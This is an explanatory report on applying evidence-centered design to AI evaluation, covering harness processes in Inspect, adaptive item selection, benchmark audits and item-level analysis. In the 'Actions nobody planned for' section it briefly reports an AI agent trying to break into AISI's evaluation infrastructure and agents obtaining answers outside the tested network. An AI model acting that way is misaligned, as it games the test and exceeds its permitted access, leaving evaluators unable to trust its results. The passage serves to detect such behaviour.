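A student who can't work the software will look like a poor problem solver. PISA's tutorials therefore make students try the main controls, and the software demonstrates an action if a student repeatedly fails to do it. Short videos reduce reading. Even so, the OECD describes students below Level 1 as mostly exploring the interface in a rudimentary way, so we may learn little from their scores about how they would solve the problem with a familiar tool.

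The draft framework cites a study of a digital science course in which students more familiar with computers learned less, because they tended to browse superficially.

The interface may matter for agents too, since differences in tools could explain part of the gap that Starace found between scaffolds on GAIA. Designers of the invented network test could give agents a tutorial in which they run a harmless command on every type of device and submit a sample report before the first problem. If an agent failed the tutorial, the designers would check the harness before blaming the agent's troubleshooting. A buyer who will use the same interface should still count any remaining trouble with it against the product.

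### Free exploration needs a purpose

Even a detailed log can be hard to interpret. A student who tries every feature of a simulation may be curious or have no idea what to do, and a long pause could mean careful thought or giving up. Shute, Kim and Razzouk write in *Evidence-centered design* that fixed sequences of actions make data more reliable but leave less room to explore. According to the OECD, designers often have to revise their tasks to add features that capture a particular action or to limit what people can do.

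Some behaviour appears only when the situation calls for it. PISA students who never get stuck give no evidence about whether they would ask for help. Comparing the students who did ask would also be misleading, because students who struggle are more likely to need help.

FaulT-Bench avoids this problem for one important behaviour by including healthy networks, which give every agent the chance to conclude that nothing is wrong.

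The invented test needs similar care if the company wants to know whether an agent asks before it disconnects a working server. If agents explore freely, one might face that choice in 2 of 30 networks and another in 15. The designers should build ten networks in which the quickest test an agent could run would cut off other users. They can also save each network just before the choice and run every agent from there several times.

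### Actions nobody planned for

People sometimes find ways to score well without using the ability being tested, and the OECD tells designers to consider this as an alternative explanation for high scores. AI agents may even attack the test itself; one tried to break into AISI's evaluation infrastructure. HYDRIVE's rules have no category for a student who leaves the aircraft simulation to read the answer in the computer's files.

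Mislevy and Gitomer describe two safeguards for cases that the designers of a measurement model didn't foresee. One is a catch-all category. A system for diagnosing nerve and muscle diseases used one for patients whose symptoms matched none of its known patterns. The other safeguard is an index of how surprising the results are under the model.

For the network test, the designers could add the category "answer obtained some other way". Its probability would rise when an agent names the right fault after running commands that couldn't have revealed it, and a reviewer would then read the log. The harness has to record what the agent does both inside and outside the simulated network.

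## Delivering the test: four processes and AI evaluation software

An evaluation harness has to choose tasks, record what the agent does, score each run and combine the scores. Almond, Steinberg and Mislevy (2002), in *Enhancing the Design and Delivery of Assessment Systems*, treat these jobs as four separate processes that exchange messages. They argue that every assessment contains all four, whether it is a medical school entrance exam or a parent riding along with a newly licensed child.

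Activity selection chooses the next task and decides when to stop. Presentation gives the task to the examinee and captures the response. Evidence identification applies the evidence rules to that response, and evidence accumulation updates the estimates of ability. People, computers or both can carry out any of these processes. All four use a shared library, which stores each task with its description, materials, scoring data and the statistical weights for interpreting the result.

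### One task round the cycle

Suppose an agent starts the invented network test, and the designers use the same small Bayesian network as before, in which planning and command knowledge each have an initial probability of 0.5.

| Process | What happens | Data from the library | Message passed on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Activity selection | It picks network 17. | Number of devices, kind of fault | Instruction: "start network 17" |
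| Presentation | It builds the network, shows the complaint and runs the agent. | Device settings, complaint, time limit | Work products: report and command log |
| Evidence identification | It compares the report with the planted fault. | Planted fault, evidence rules | Observation: "fault found: no" |
| Evidence accumulation | It applies Bayes' rule. | Chances of success (0.85 and 0.20) | Scoring record: planning 0.37, commands 0.37 |

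The scoring record holds the current estimates, which activity selection can use to choose the next task. A second diagnosis task would raise the planning estimate to 0.47 if the agent succeeds or lower it to 0.34 if it fails. The commands task from the earlier calculation would lower the estimate to 0.25 if the agent succeeds or raise it to 0.48 if it fails. The commands task is the better choice for learning about planning because its expected change is 0.11, compared with 0.05 for the diagnosis task.

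Almond and colleagues describe the same strategy for a test of Chinese in which students hear a word and write its character. If a student does badly, the test switches to listening tasks, and then to writing tasks once it is clear the student can recognise the words.

Designers also have to decide how much of the response to pass on for scoring. In a multiple-choice version of the Chinese test, the software could pass on the exact position of the mouse click, the option chosen, or only whether the answer was right. Almond and colleagues prefer the option chosen, because the click's position depends on the screen layout and recording only whether the answer was right doesn't show what kind of mistake was made. If a harness kept only the agent's final report, designers couldn't count redundant checks. Full logs of agents' runs are large, but AISI reports that better storage has made them about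 ten times smaller on typical agent benchmarks.

### How current harnesses divide the work

Inspect, AISI's open-source evaluation framework, has components for all four processes:

| Process | Component in Inspect | Usual setting | What designers can use instead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Activity selection | Dataset | Every task in a fixed list | A program that chooses tasks from earlier results |
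| Presentation | Solver or agent, often in an isolated "sandbox" | A model with a prompt and tools | An outside agent such as Claude Code |
| Evidence identification | Scorer | Text matching, an answer key or a model grader | A custom scorer, such as one that inspects the sandbox |
| Evidence accumulation | Reducer and metrics | The mean over repeats, then accuracy and its standard error | A custom metric |

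In another harness, lm-evaluation-harness, one component, also called a scorer, can both score the answers and combine the scores. It can combine them by mean, median or several measures of how well a model predicts text. If designers run each question several times, the harness keeps only the first result by default.

AI evaluation software supports presentation and evidence identification the most. Inspect can run agents that other companies built, and designers can chain scorers so that an expensive one runs only on the answers that cheaper ones couldn't score conclusively.

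Activity selection is more flexible than it used to be. According to AISI's *Sample Sources*, a dataset is normally static, but a program can now add tasks during a run, for example by adding harder ones until the model fails. AISI's *Early Stopping* describes a way to skip tasks or repeats that would add little. Designers can use these features to apply selection rules they write themselves.

Evidence accumulation has changed less. AISI's *Changelog* (2026), which covers versions up to 0.3.287 (31 October), lists new confidence intervals for averages, including one that accounts for related results. Designers who want a Bayesian network could add one as a custom metric.

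Averaging over repeats can also discard information that the scorer recorded. Inspect labels wrong answers and missing answers separately, but AISI's *Scoring Policy* explains that the default mean over repeats turns "no answer" into zero and erases the label. In the network test, a wrong report, unlike a missing report, sends a technician to the wrong device. A company that cares about this difference should count wrong and missing reports separately.

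### Choosing items by estimated ability

Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, adapt a method that educational testers call computerized adaptive testing. They took published results from 102 language models and fitted a separate item response theory (IRT) model to each of six benchmarks. This gave every item a difficulty b and a discrimination a. To test a new model, the software repeats three steps until it has used a set number of items:

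1. It estimates the model's ability from the answers so far.
2. It calculates how informative each unused item would be at that ability.
3. It gives the model the most informative item and scores the answer.

The final score is the estimate of ability, not a percentage. The measure of how informative an item is, called Fisher information, is

I = a² × P × (1 − P)

where P is the model's chance of success. For a given a, information is highest when P is 50%. Suppose a is 1 throughout the invented network test. A network whose difficulty matches the agent's ability gives 0.25 units of information. One that is 3 units harder, which the agent would solve about 5% of the time, gives 0.045. The standard error of the ability estimate is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the total information. Reaching a standard error of 0.5 therefore takes 16 well-matched networks or 89 of the harder ones.

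Hofmann and colleagues tested the method on six open models with 2.8 to 65 billion parameters, using 61 to 94 versions of each, saved at different points in training. They compared it with random selection, scored either as a percentage or as IRT ability. "Rank error" below is the difference between a model's ranks on two benchmarks that test the same ability. "Fluctuation" is how much scores jump between successive versions, relative to the overall change during training. Lower is better for both.

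| Measure | Items | Random items, percentage | Random items, IRT ability | Adaptive items, IRT ability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rank error | 10 | 20.0 | 14.1 | 10.1 |
| Rank error | 100 | 16.9 | 10.6 | 8.7 |
| Rank error | 500 | 9.1 | 8.4 | 8.3 |
| Fluctuation | 10 | 29.0 | 18.2 | 10.7 |
| Fluctuation | 100 | 19.8 | 17.8 | 6.1 |
| Fluctuation | 500 | 10.2 | 10.9 | 4.9 |

Adaptive selection improves both measures when there are few items, but with 500 items it barely changes the rank error while more than halving the fluctuation. Hofmann and colleagues also compared their method with metabench, a fixed subset that another team chose with IRT. At an average of 143 items per benchmark, the rank errors were almost equal (8.7 for metabench and 8.6 for adaptive selection), but metabench's scores fluctuated three times as much. Steadier scores help a developer monitoring a model during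 training. A company choosing between two finished agents cares more about their ranking, and a good fixed subset may be enough for that.

The fluctuation figures need some caution because the formula divides by the difference between the first and last scores. A model whose last score is close to its first can therefore get a very large value. This may be why percentages on the full benchmarks appear to fluctuate more (23.8) than percentages on 500 random items (10.2), even though more items should make scores steadier.

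Adaptive selection also avoids many faulty items. Random samples of 100 questions from MMLU, a large set of exam questions, contained 0.75 mislabelled questions on average, while adaptive samples contained 0.01. Strong models often "fail" questions with wrong answer keys, so these questions have low discrimination and the software rarely chooses them. The software can also stop once the estimate is precise enough. For one model on one benchmark, that took about 20 items early in training and more than 80 midway through.

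### Where adaptive selection could fail

The method works best for models similar to those used to estimate the item statistics. Items that none of the 102 models solved all get the same maximum difficulty. The software would soon give these items to a much stronger model, with no information about which were harder. Hofmann and colleagues therefore recommend refitting the IRT models regularly. For agent benchmarks, the shortage of examinees makes the item statistics less reliable to begin with.

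A single ability scale can also hide a decline. When Hofmann and colleagues fitted one IRT model to all six benchmarks, the estimated ability of the language model Amber-6.7B rose during training even though it was becoming less truthful. They fitted a separate IRT model for each benchmark partly for this reason.

Choosing items only for the information they provide can also reduce coverage, for example by filling the whole network test with items on missing routes. Almond and colleagues therefore build coverage quotas into the selection process. Another approach keeps every item and varies only the number of repeats. Pilditch's *Knowing When to Stop* presents optstop, an AISI tool that continues sampling where results are uncertain and stops where estimates are precise or stable enough.

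Adaptive tests also take longer, because each choice depends on the previous result. If every network takes 30 minutes, a harness can run thirty networks chosen in advance in parallel in half an hour, but running them one at a time would take 15 hours. Running them in three batches of ten would take an hour and a half.

### Rescoring old runs and tracing faults

Suppose the designers run an agent on all 240 networks and then realise they need a rule against leaving the network under test. If the harness saved complete logs, they can apply the new rule without running the agent again. AISI's *Scoring Workflow* explains how to do this in Inspect, either keeping the old scores beside the new ones or overwriting them. Designers can also have several grader models score the same answers to see how much the choice of grader matters. AISI's *inspect score* warns that the command runs code named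 in the log, which is a security risk, so evaluators should use it only on logs they trust.

Replacing the measurement model takes even less work. If designers saved the observations from each run, they can switch from an average to a Bayesian network without rerunning the agent or the scorers. They can also reuse the same tasks in a test with a different purpose.

Separate processes also make it easier to find a fault and decide how to repair it. AISI's changelog for Inspect records two recent examples. Before the release of 6 October 2026, two text-matching scorers gave full marks if cleaning up the correct answer left nothing to compare. That fault was in evidence identification, so evaluators can correct affected results by rescoring the logs. The release of 9 October fixed a presentation fault that could move a prompt's text after its images. Evaluators need to rerun affected tests because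 the model answered a differently arranged prompt.

### Log formats that several tools can read

Outsiders can do this kind of checking only if they can read the logs. Educational testers have a standard from an international consortium, called Question and Test Interoperability. Mislevy and Riconscente explain that it builds on the four processes and standardises the kinds of message that pass between them, without restricting the content. One company's scoring program can then work with another company's tasks.

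In AI evaluation, Inspect's log format already works with tools from more than one organisation. AISI's *inspect log* describes commands that print any Inspect log as JSON, a common text format for data, along with a schema that defines its structure. Transluce's tool Docent imports these logs and turns each attempt at a task into an "agent run", keeping the messages, scores, target answer and repeat number. But the format is AISI's own, so tools that read it have to keep up with AISI's changes.

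Besides the messages and scores, the log of an adaptive test should include the ability estimate before each task was chosen, the item statistics and the version of the selection rule, so that someone else can check why the agent got each task.

### Why a fixed list may still be better

A simple pipeline is easier to reproduce than an adaptive test, because another laboratory can run the same thirty networks and compare the results one by one. In an adaptive test, a lucky success on the first network could change the tasks that follow. Rescoring an adaptive test is also harder to interpret, because if a new rule turns an early success into a failure, the agent should have received different tasks from that point on.

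According to Inspect's documentation, when a run adds tasks as it goes, the log's dataset description lists only the initial tasks, so a tool that relies on this list will undercount. Until 28 October 2026, one function for reading logs missed the added tasks entirely. Inspect can also choose whole groups of tasks using earlier results, but AISI's *Task Sources* notes that Inspect's retry and rescoring functions require a fixed set.

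Repeating tasks can also cause trouble. Suppose a program runs each task twice and adds a harder task after every success, up to level 10. AISI warns that each successful repeat produces its own follow-up, so an agent that always succeeds would get one task at level 1, two at level 2 and 512 at level 10, unless the designers prevent it.

These are reasons to avoid adaptive selection in some tests, but not reasons to merge the four processes. Almond and colleagues count a fixed sequence as one selection strategy, and the percentage correct as one way to accumulate evidence, which weights every task equally at one. Both are sensible choices for a company comparing two products on thirty networks. Adaptive selection is more useful to a developer who tests a new version every week and has reliable statistics for all 240 networks. That developer could give every version the same ten networks,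 to keep results directly comparable, and choose the other twenty adaptively.

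## Auditing existing language benchmarks with the framework

In August 2024, Yu Lu Liu and five colleagues published Evidence-Centered Benchmark Design (ECBD), an adaptation of ECD for language benchmarks. Designers can use the framework to plan new benchmarks, and critics to examine existing ones. In the paper, the team applied it to three well-known benchmarks.

### Five modules and twenty questions

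Anyone who uses ECBD starts with the benchmark's intended use: which systems it is for, who will use the results, and how they should interpret them. Five modules follow, each based on one of ECD's models:

| ECBD module | ECD model | What designers specify |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capability | Competency model | The capabilities they want to measure, with definitions |
| Content | Task model | The pool of available test items |
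| Adaptation | Presentation model | How to instruct or prepare each system for the items |
| Assembly | Assembly model | Which items to use, and whether they give enough evidence |
| Evidence | Evidence model | How to score each response and combine the scores |

The team replaced "model" with "module" because "model" in this field usually means an AI system. They replaced "task" with "content" because language researchers use "task" for a whole category of problems, such as question answering, rather than a single exam question. "Adaptation" covers more than "presentation", since a tester can retrain a language model for a test as well as change its instructions.

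For each module, designers must describe their choices, justify them, and support the justification with evidence. A justification is a hypothesis about how a choice helps to measure the capability. The support can be theoretical, such as research on how to define the capability, or empirical, such as a study that compares automatic scores with human ones. The team's worksheet has 20 questions: two on intended use, three on each of the first four modules, and six on the evidence module, split evenly between scoring and combining scores.

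For the assembly module of the invented network test, the designers might answer as follows:

- **Describe:** We draw 30 of the 240 networks, with a quota for each size and each kind of fault.
- **Justify:** Without quotas, the sample might contain mostly small networks and flatter an agent that fails on large ones.
- **Support:** We ran four agents on all 240 networks, and their success rates on the 30 were close to their rates on the full set.

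Designers can write the first two answers without testing anything, but the last one requires an experiment. To show why such checks matter, *ECBD* cites earlier research on stereotyping benchmarks, which found an item stating that Afghanistan borders Pakistan and that most people there are Muslim. Both statements are true, so a model that favours the item isn't showing a harmful stereotype.

### Three audits

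BoolQ (2019) is a set of yes/no questions that real users asked. SuperGLUE (2019) combines eight existing datasets into a test of general language understanding. HELM (2022) covered 15 existing datasets at release and was designed to assess language models "in their totality". SuperGLUE and HELM both include BoolQ.

For each benchmark, one member of the team read the paper that introduced it, then reread it while filling in the worksheet. At least two others checked the answers against the paper, and the group discussed any disagreements. The group also resolved ambiguities in the worksheet's questions during the audits, so the audits helped develop the worksheet and were not an independent test of it. The completed worksheets are public.

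The papers described design choices much better than they justified them. They gave little information about who should use the results and how, and HELM explicitly leaves this to its users. HELM gives every model the same five worked examples for each dataset, but BoolQ and SuperGLUE don't prescribe how to prepare a model. So two teams could get different SuperGLUE scores from the same model if one prepared it better.

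HELM uses at most 1,000 items per dataset, and the team found no description of how these items were selected. HELM and SuperGLUE mostly justify their scoring methods by calling them standard or by following earlier work. HELM's treatment of social bias suggests that a standard method can be wrong for a new purpose.

### From causal reasoning to language understanding

SuperGLUE is meant to measure general language understanding, but its dataset descriptions mention narrower abilities, such as causal reasoning. *ECBD* points out that the SuperGLUE paper neither defines these abilities nor explains how they contribute to general understanding. In ECD's terms, the competency model lists some variables but leaves out the relations between them.

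Those relations determine how to read an overall score. Suppose two models both average 80% across eight datasets. One scores 80% on each, while the other scores 40% on causal reasoning and about 86% on the other seven. If causal reasoning is one useful skill among many, the two models may understand language about equally well. If nobody can understand ordinary text without it, the second model has a serious weakness that the average hides. A designer would have to decide which account is right before using a plain average.

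HELM does better here because it states that seven qualities, including accuracy and calibration, contribute to a system's practical usefulness. But it defines accuracy as an umbrella term for the usual accuracy metrics. This makes the ability and its score the same thing, so nobody can ask whether the score measures the ability well.

### Measuring social bias with yes/no questions

HELM also reuses BoolQ to measure social bias. BoolQ collected its questions to test whether models can answer them, and the audit found no argument or evidence that the same questions would reveal bias. Data can be reused for a new purpose, but that purpose requires a new warrant. HELM would have to explain what a biased model would do differently on these questions, and then show that biased models do it.

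HELM's bias metric counts words associated with different groups in a model's output. For instance, the names "Gomez" and "Martinez" count towards the group "Hispanic". The metric then compares the counts with a uniform distribution, in which every group appears equally often. A model that answers a BoolQ question with only "yes" or "no" produces no such words to count.

Even for longer outputs, the metric depends on choices that need a defence. Suppose a model writes news summaries containing 60 names from the "White" list, 30 from the "Hispanic" list and 10 from the "Asian" list. A simple measure of distance from the uniform distribution is half the sum of the differences between the actual and expected shares:

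(|0.60 − 0.33| + |0.30 − 0.33| + |0.10 − 0.33|) / 2 ≈ 0.27

If the summaries are about a city where the three groups make up 60%, 30% and 10% of the population, comparing the summaries with the population would give a distance of zero. A different model could get a perfect score on the uniform comparison by naming all three groups equally often, even if it mentioned Hispanic people only in stories about crime.

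HELM describes its groups and word lists well, but the audit found little explanation of why it uses those groups to measure racial bias, or why equal representation is the right standard. HELM also treats bias, fairness and toxicity as measurable without knowledge of the wider social context. What counts as bias often depends on that context, and the invented summaries show how much it can matter.

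### What the audits leave open

The ECBD team acknowledges that three benchmarks can't represent the whole field, and none of the three generates new items during testing. The audits also depend on the team's reading of the papers that introduced the benchmarks, the only sources it consulted. HELM's method for selecting items might be in its code, for example. The findings therefore cover only what the makers reported, not everything they did or knew.

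The team left it to future research to test whether ECBD helps people design better benchmarks or understand results. As of December 2026, nobody outside the team appears to have published a completed worksheet or a test of its effects. The team also warns that the worksheet could become a box-ticking exercise.

Other researchers have done similar audits with their own methods. *Whose Data, Whose Benchmark?* (2026) found that documentation specifies where data came from more clearly than who should use the evaluation, which agrees with ECBD's finding on intended use. *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* (2026) cites Mislevy and uses a benchmark's claims to determine what work product they require. For example, the benchmark OfficeQA Pro claims to test reasoning grounded in source documents, so correct use of the sources is a requirement even where a task asks only for a final number.

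### A review of 445 benchmarks

*Measuring what Matters* covers a much broader sample. Andrew Bean and colleagues began with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences and used keywords to narrow them to 2,189. A language model screened out clearly unsuitable articles, and 29 experts examined the remaining 522 and kept 445. For each article, they recorded the definition of the target ability, the method for choosing tasks, the scoring method and the justification for the claims.

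| Design choice | ECBD's three audits | Review of 445 articles |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Definition of the ability | Often poor or inconsistent | 78.2% gave a definition, but 47.8% of the definitions were contested |
| Source of items | Two of three benchmarks reused existing datasets | 42.6% took at least some data from existing benchmarks |
| Selection of items | Little explanation | 12.3% used only data that were readily at hand |
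| Scoring | Automatic metrics, often justified by custom | 81.3% used exact matching for at least some items |
| Evidence of validity | Rare | 53.4% presented some |

Only 16.0% of the reviewed articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. According to the review, reused items can also bring hidden limits. For example, writers of a no-calculator mathematics exam choose numbers that keep the arithmetic simple, so a benchmark made from that exam can't show how models would handle harder numbers.

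The two projects' results in the last row of the table don't necessarily conflict, because the projects applied different standards. The reviewers counted an article if it offered any evidence of validity, even just a suggestion that the design captured users' intentions better. ECBD requires separate support for every module. A benchmark with realistic tasks and an unexamined scoring method could therefore meet the reviewers' standard but not ECBD's.

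The review's percentages are also less exact than they look. One main reviewer coded each article, and a second person independently coded a random sample of 46. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.524 on a scale where 1 is perfect. For a yes/no question, that corresponds to giving the same answer about 76% of the time. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without presenting them at these conferences. Still, the broad pattern extends beyond ECBD's three examples. In medicine, *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2025) found that only 30 of 56 benchmarks had a convincing analysis of whether their items covered the claimed subject.

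One of the review's eight recommendations is to test separately any skill that a benchmark requires but doesn't intend to measure. GSM8K, a set of primary-school mathematics problems, requires arithmetic as well as reasoning. Its creators gave their own model a calculator, but Bean and colleagues would prefer to build help with arithmetic into the test, so that every model gets the same help. For instance, the test could accept a mathematical expression as the answer and have the scoring software calculate the result.

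### What the answers reveal

An auditor who reads only documents can find a missing argument, but can't tell whether a given question works. The next step is to examine the questions themselves. *BenchBrowser* (2026) searches about 70,000 benchmark items for those relevant to a given ability, such as writing code in a certain programming language. For most abilities, it found far too many items on some aspects of the ability and almost none on others.

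Models' answers provide another kind of evidence. In *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases*, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue that evaluators should publish every item, the test conditions, and each model's response and score. Ziang Xiao worked on both this paper and ECBD. Jiang and colleagues illustrate the argument with results from 66 models released before November 2023 on 567 items from MMLU, a large set of exam questions. They also use results from 72 models released after June 2024 on 1,000 items from MMLU-Pro, its harder successor.

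Their measure of discrimination is simpler than the one in item response theory. For each item i, they calculated

rᵢ = correlation(xᵢ, T − xᵢ)

where xᵢ is a model's score on the item and T is its total score. Subtracting xᵢ prevents the item from being correlated with itself. For one MMLU item, rᵢ was 0.84. On two others it was near zero or negative, and models that did well on the rest of the benchmark tended to do worse on them.

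A negative discrimination value can reveal a wrong answer key, an ambiguous question or a misleading clue. A value near zero may just mean that almost every model solves the item. Many MMLU-Pro items were very easy for the newer models, although the benchmark was meant to be harder than MMLU. MMLU-Pro had far fewer items with low or negative discrimination than MMLU, but it still had some, even though experts had reviewed them. An auditor who relied only on the report of expert review would have missed these items.

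Jiang and colleagues warn against comparing the difficulty of the two benchmarks, because the results come from different models. Discrimination also depends on which models are in the sample, as the SWE-bench Verified results showed. Running the same models on both benchmarks would therefore be a fairer test of whether MMLU-Pro's items are better.

### Deduction or a preference for wolves

Models' answers can also show that a benchmark measures something unintended. One task in bAbI, an older set of short reasoning problems, is meant to test basic deduction. For example, a model might read that wolves are afraid of mice and that Emily is a wolf, then have to say what Emily is afraid of. Jiang and colleagues used factor analysis to group 1,000 such items by which models got them right.

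The items formed three groups that largely followed the correct answer, with most of the "wolf" items in one group. If the items tested only deduction, the animal named in the answer should not matter. Some models apparently preferred certain animals, perhaps because wolves are frightening in most stories. A model that always answers "wolf" would get every "wolf" item right without any deduction. Its average score would look like weak deductive ability, but its item-level results would show that it was right only when the answer was "wolf".

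On MMLU-Pro, the team found four main factors, and they cut across school subjects. Two physics questions, for example, could depend on different factors. GPT-5 read the 100 items most closely tied to each factor and suggested names, which the researchers revised:

- multi-step quantitative reasoning
- recall of subject knowledge with simple reasoning
- understanding and explaining concepts
- applying knowledge to cases

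They then checked the names against two other benchmarks. Scores on the quantitative items correlated positively with scores on both GPQA (graduate-level science questions) and Omni-MATH (olympiad mathematics). Scores on the case-based items correlated more strongly with GPQA than with Omni-MATH, and scores on the recall and concept items correlated weakly with both. These results fit the names, but the researchers treat them as descriptive.

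### When a bias test follows reasoning ability

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) extended this kind of check across benchmarks. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and excluded eight that gave unreliable or nearly identical results. They then tested whether benchmarks said to measure the same concept ranked the models in a similar order, and whether benchmarks for different concepts ranked them differently.

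Surprisingly, accuracy on BBQ, a widely used test of social bias, correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. The average correlation was 0.15 higher (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23). A typical BBQ item states that Maria and John often go to the gym together, then asks who is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model might choose John because it is prejudiced or because it reasons badly. Desai and colleagues note that BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result in recent commercial model releases, so a developer could improve its reported bias result just by making the model better at reasoning.

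The analysis doesn't control for general ability, which affects scores on most benchmarks and may explain part of the 0.15. The bias benchmarks also agree poorly with each other, perhaps because bias has many forms. But the gym item is a separate reason to doubt BBQ accuracy as a measure of bias, since reading it is enough to see how weak reasoning would lower the score.

Benchmarks that shared a scoring format, such as multiple choice or grading by a language model, tended to rank models similarly even when they were supposed to measure different things. In one analysis, a shared format predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as a shared concept did (0.275 against 0.138). A designer who picks a scoring method because it is standard may therefore be changing what the benchmark measures. Desai and colleagues have released their data, so makers of a new benchmark can compare rankings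 at low cost by running some of the same models on it.

### Publishing every response

Jiang and colleagues built OpenEval to show that publishing item-level data is practical. It is a public collection of more than 160,000 items and 10.7 million responses from 444 models. Each record keeps the original item separate from the exact input the model received, and includes the model's settings, so an auditor can check whether a low score came from the question or from how the tester presented it. Open Eval Commons, the non-profit organisation that hosts the collection, now lists 10.9 million rows. One recent contribution added 2,074 items with responses from 25 models. By the team's count, each dataset covers between 11 and 252 models, so item statistics are much more reliable for some benchmarks than for others.

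The main objection is that developers may train models on published items, deliberately or not. Some researchers would therefore encrypt test data or keep it behind a controlled interface. Jiang and colleagues reply that secrecy favours whoever already has access, and that open data help outsiders detect contamination. However, detecting contamination doesn't repair the test. In the invented network test, the designers could publish complete records for retired networks, and only scores and task features for those still in use. Outsiders could then calculate discrimination for all 240 networks, but they couldn't find out why a particular network behaved oddly until it was retired.

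## Benchmarks built from a competency model

Benchmark makers can avoid some of the gaps that audits find by deciding what they want to claim before they write any tasks. Two education teams have done this. A Russian team, which cites ECD, built a multiple-choice test of teaching knowledge. A British team never mentions ECD but followed more of its steps than the Russian team did when building L2-Bench, which tests how well AI systems can design language teaching.

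### A Russian test for teaching assistants

In *A Novel Psychometrics-Based Approach to Developing Professional Competency Benchmark*, Kardanova, Ivanova and colleagues (2024) asked whether a language model could work as a teacher's assistant. They started from Russia's official job standards for teachers and picked out duties that a teacher could hand over. From these they wrote six outcomes to assess, such as preparing assignments, reviewing students' work and designing a learning programme for one student. SberDevices, a Russian technology company, funded the project.

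Experts then divided the field into 16 topics, including classroom management, project-based learning and the teaching of mathematics. They also chose three levels from Bloom's taxonomy, which ranks learning goals by how much thought they demand. The three levels were reproducing facts, understanding them and applying them. A blueprint linked the outcomes, topics and levels, and every item had to fit one topic and one level.

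The 34 item writers, about two for each area, included professors, school principals and teachers. All took training in writing test items. They were instructed to avoid well-known sources and clues that only a machine could use. Each item then went through three reviews. Subject supervisors checked its content, level and answer key, test specialists checked it against general rules for multiple-choice questions, and the project's managers checked it against the rules specific to AI. The result was 3,936 original items.

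### What GPT-4's 39.2% can support

Kardanova and colleagues tested one model, GPT-4, which answered 39.2% of the items correctly. They concluded that its knowledge was too limited for teachers to rely on it. Their own method gives several reasons to doubt that this score is enough to support that conclusion.

One reason is the gap between the outcomes and the items. In one "application" item, a young teacher's first-graders come from migrant families and speak little Russian, and the model must choose which language strategy she should use. The right option is to talk to the children constantly, in simple words. A model that picks it has recognised good advice, but it hasn't planned a lesson or spoken to a child. Kardanova and colleagues acknowledge that multiple-choice questions may miss higher-order thinking. They also report scores by content area and level rather than by outcome, so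 GPT-4 got no score for reviewing students' work or for any of the other five outcomes.

The scoring was also strict. On items with several right answers, GPT-4 got no credit unless it chose exactly the right set. If a model judged each of five options correctly 83% of the time, independently of the others, it would get the whole item right only 0.83⁵ ≈ 39% of the time. The prompt also required GPT-4 to reply with letters alone, so it could not write out its reasoning first.

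The paper recommends item response theory (IRT) and warns that one run of one model can't even show how difficult an item is. But it reports only a percentage from one model and leaves the IRT analysis to a forthcoming article, which doesn't appear to have come out in English as of December 2026. The experts predicted how many students would solve each item, but the paper reports no results from students or teachers, so we can't tell whether the model's 39.2% is worse than a new teacher would do.

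Scores ranged from 61.0% on classroom management to 28.2% on project-based learning. With about 250 items per area, the standard error is roughly 3 points, so chance doesn't explain the gap. But different people wrote the items for each area, and some may have written harder ones.

### Totals that don't fit

The scores for the three levels can't all be right as printed. GPT-4's overall score is a weighted average of its scores on the levels, so it can't be lower than all three. The paper also gives the level scores for each content area, which makes a check possible:

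| Level | Printed total | Average of the 16 areas |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reproduction | 43.9% | 39.5% |
| Understanding | 48.2% | 40.6% |
| Application | 41% | 35.1% |
| All items | 39.2% | – |

The averages fit the overall score, so the printed totals are probably wrong. If they are, GPT-4's lead in understanding over reproduction, which Kardanova and colleagues try to explain, shrinks from 4.3 points to about 1. Application is the weakest level either way.

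The number of items is also inconsistent, with 3,936 in the text and 3,963 in the results. GPT-4's 1,541 correct answers are 39.2% of the total only if there are 3,936 items, so 3,963 is probably a mistake. The table of content areas lists only 14 of the 16. Subtracting those 14 from the totals gives GPT-4 a score of about 27% in the other two combined, which is lower than its score in any listed area.

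Another problem with the reproduction score is that it describes only GPT-4's recall of harder facts. The paper explains that the developers left out very simple factual questions because models already do well on them. But it also warns designers against choosing content because models find it hard, since the test would then stop reflecting what teachers need.

The 39.2% result is now mainly of historical interest. In *OpenLearnLM Benchmark* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026), seven newer models scored between 73% and 90% on a different multiple-choice test of pedagogy. Each question on that test has four options and one right answer, so the two results aren't on the same scale and the difference between them doesn't measure progress.

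### How L2-Bench defines its tasks

In L2-Bench, models produce work instead of choosing an answer. Oxford University Press developed the benchmark with a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute. Edgell, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) cite Messick on validity but never name ECD in the L2-Bench paper or its appendices, so the benchmark resembles ECD without being an explicit use of it.

The competency model has 12 competencies, such as planning a lesson and giving feedback, divided into 31 sub-competencies. To build it, the team compared five established frameworks for language teachers and described what practitioners do rather than what they know. The team then wrote trial tasks, which exposed vague or missing sub-competencies, and revised the list. It also added how to hold a practice conversation with a learner, such as when to take a turn, because the frameworks didn't cover this.

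Thirty-three context variables serve as task model variables, including the learner's age, class size, internet access and the teacher's experience. Some also change the scoring. For example, suiting the learner's age is worth 10 points for young children and 2 for adults. Language models drafted the tasks, scoring criteria and reference answers. Experts revised the drafts, and a separate expert approved them.

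Every task has three layers of pass/fail criteria. In one, a learner who reads and writes English well asks why they panic when they have to speak it:

| Layer | Shared by | Criteria for this task | Points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Task | This task only | Explains the anxiety; offers ways to manage it | 8; 7 |
| Consensus | Tasks on the same sub-competency | Shows empathy; builds confidence in one's own ability; encourages self-directed learning | 7; 5; 4 |
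| Universal | All tasks | Suits the learner's level of English; is culturally inappropriate | 9; −10 |

The score is the points earned, minus any penalty, divided by the 40 positive points available. A reply that meets every criterion except empathy gets 33/40, or 82.5%, even though the task is meant to test how well a model handles a learner's emotions. This rule is compensatory, meaning that points on other criteria can make up for a lack of empathy, and the paper doesn't test whether it suits the competency.

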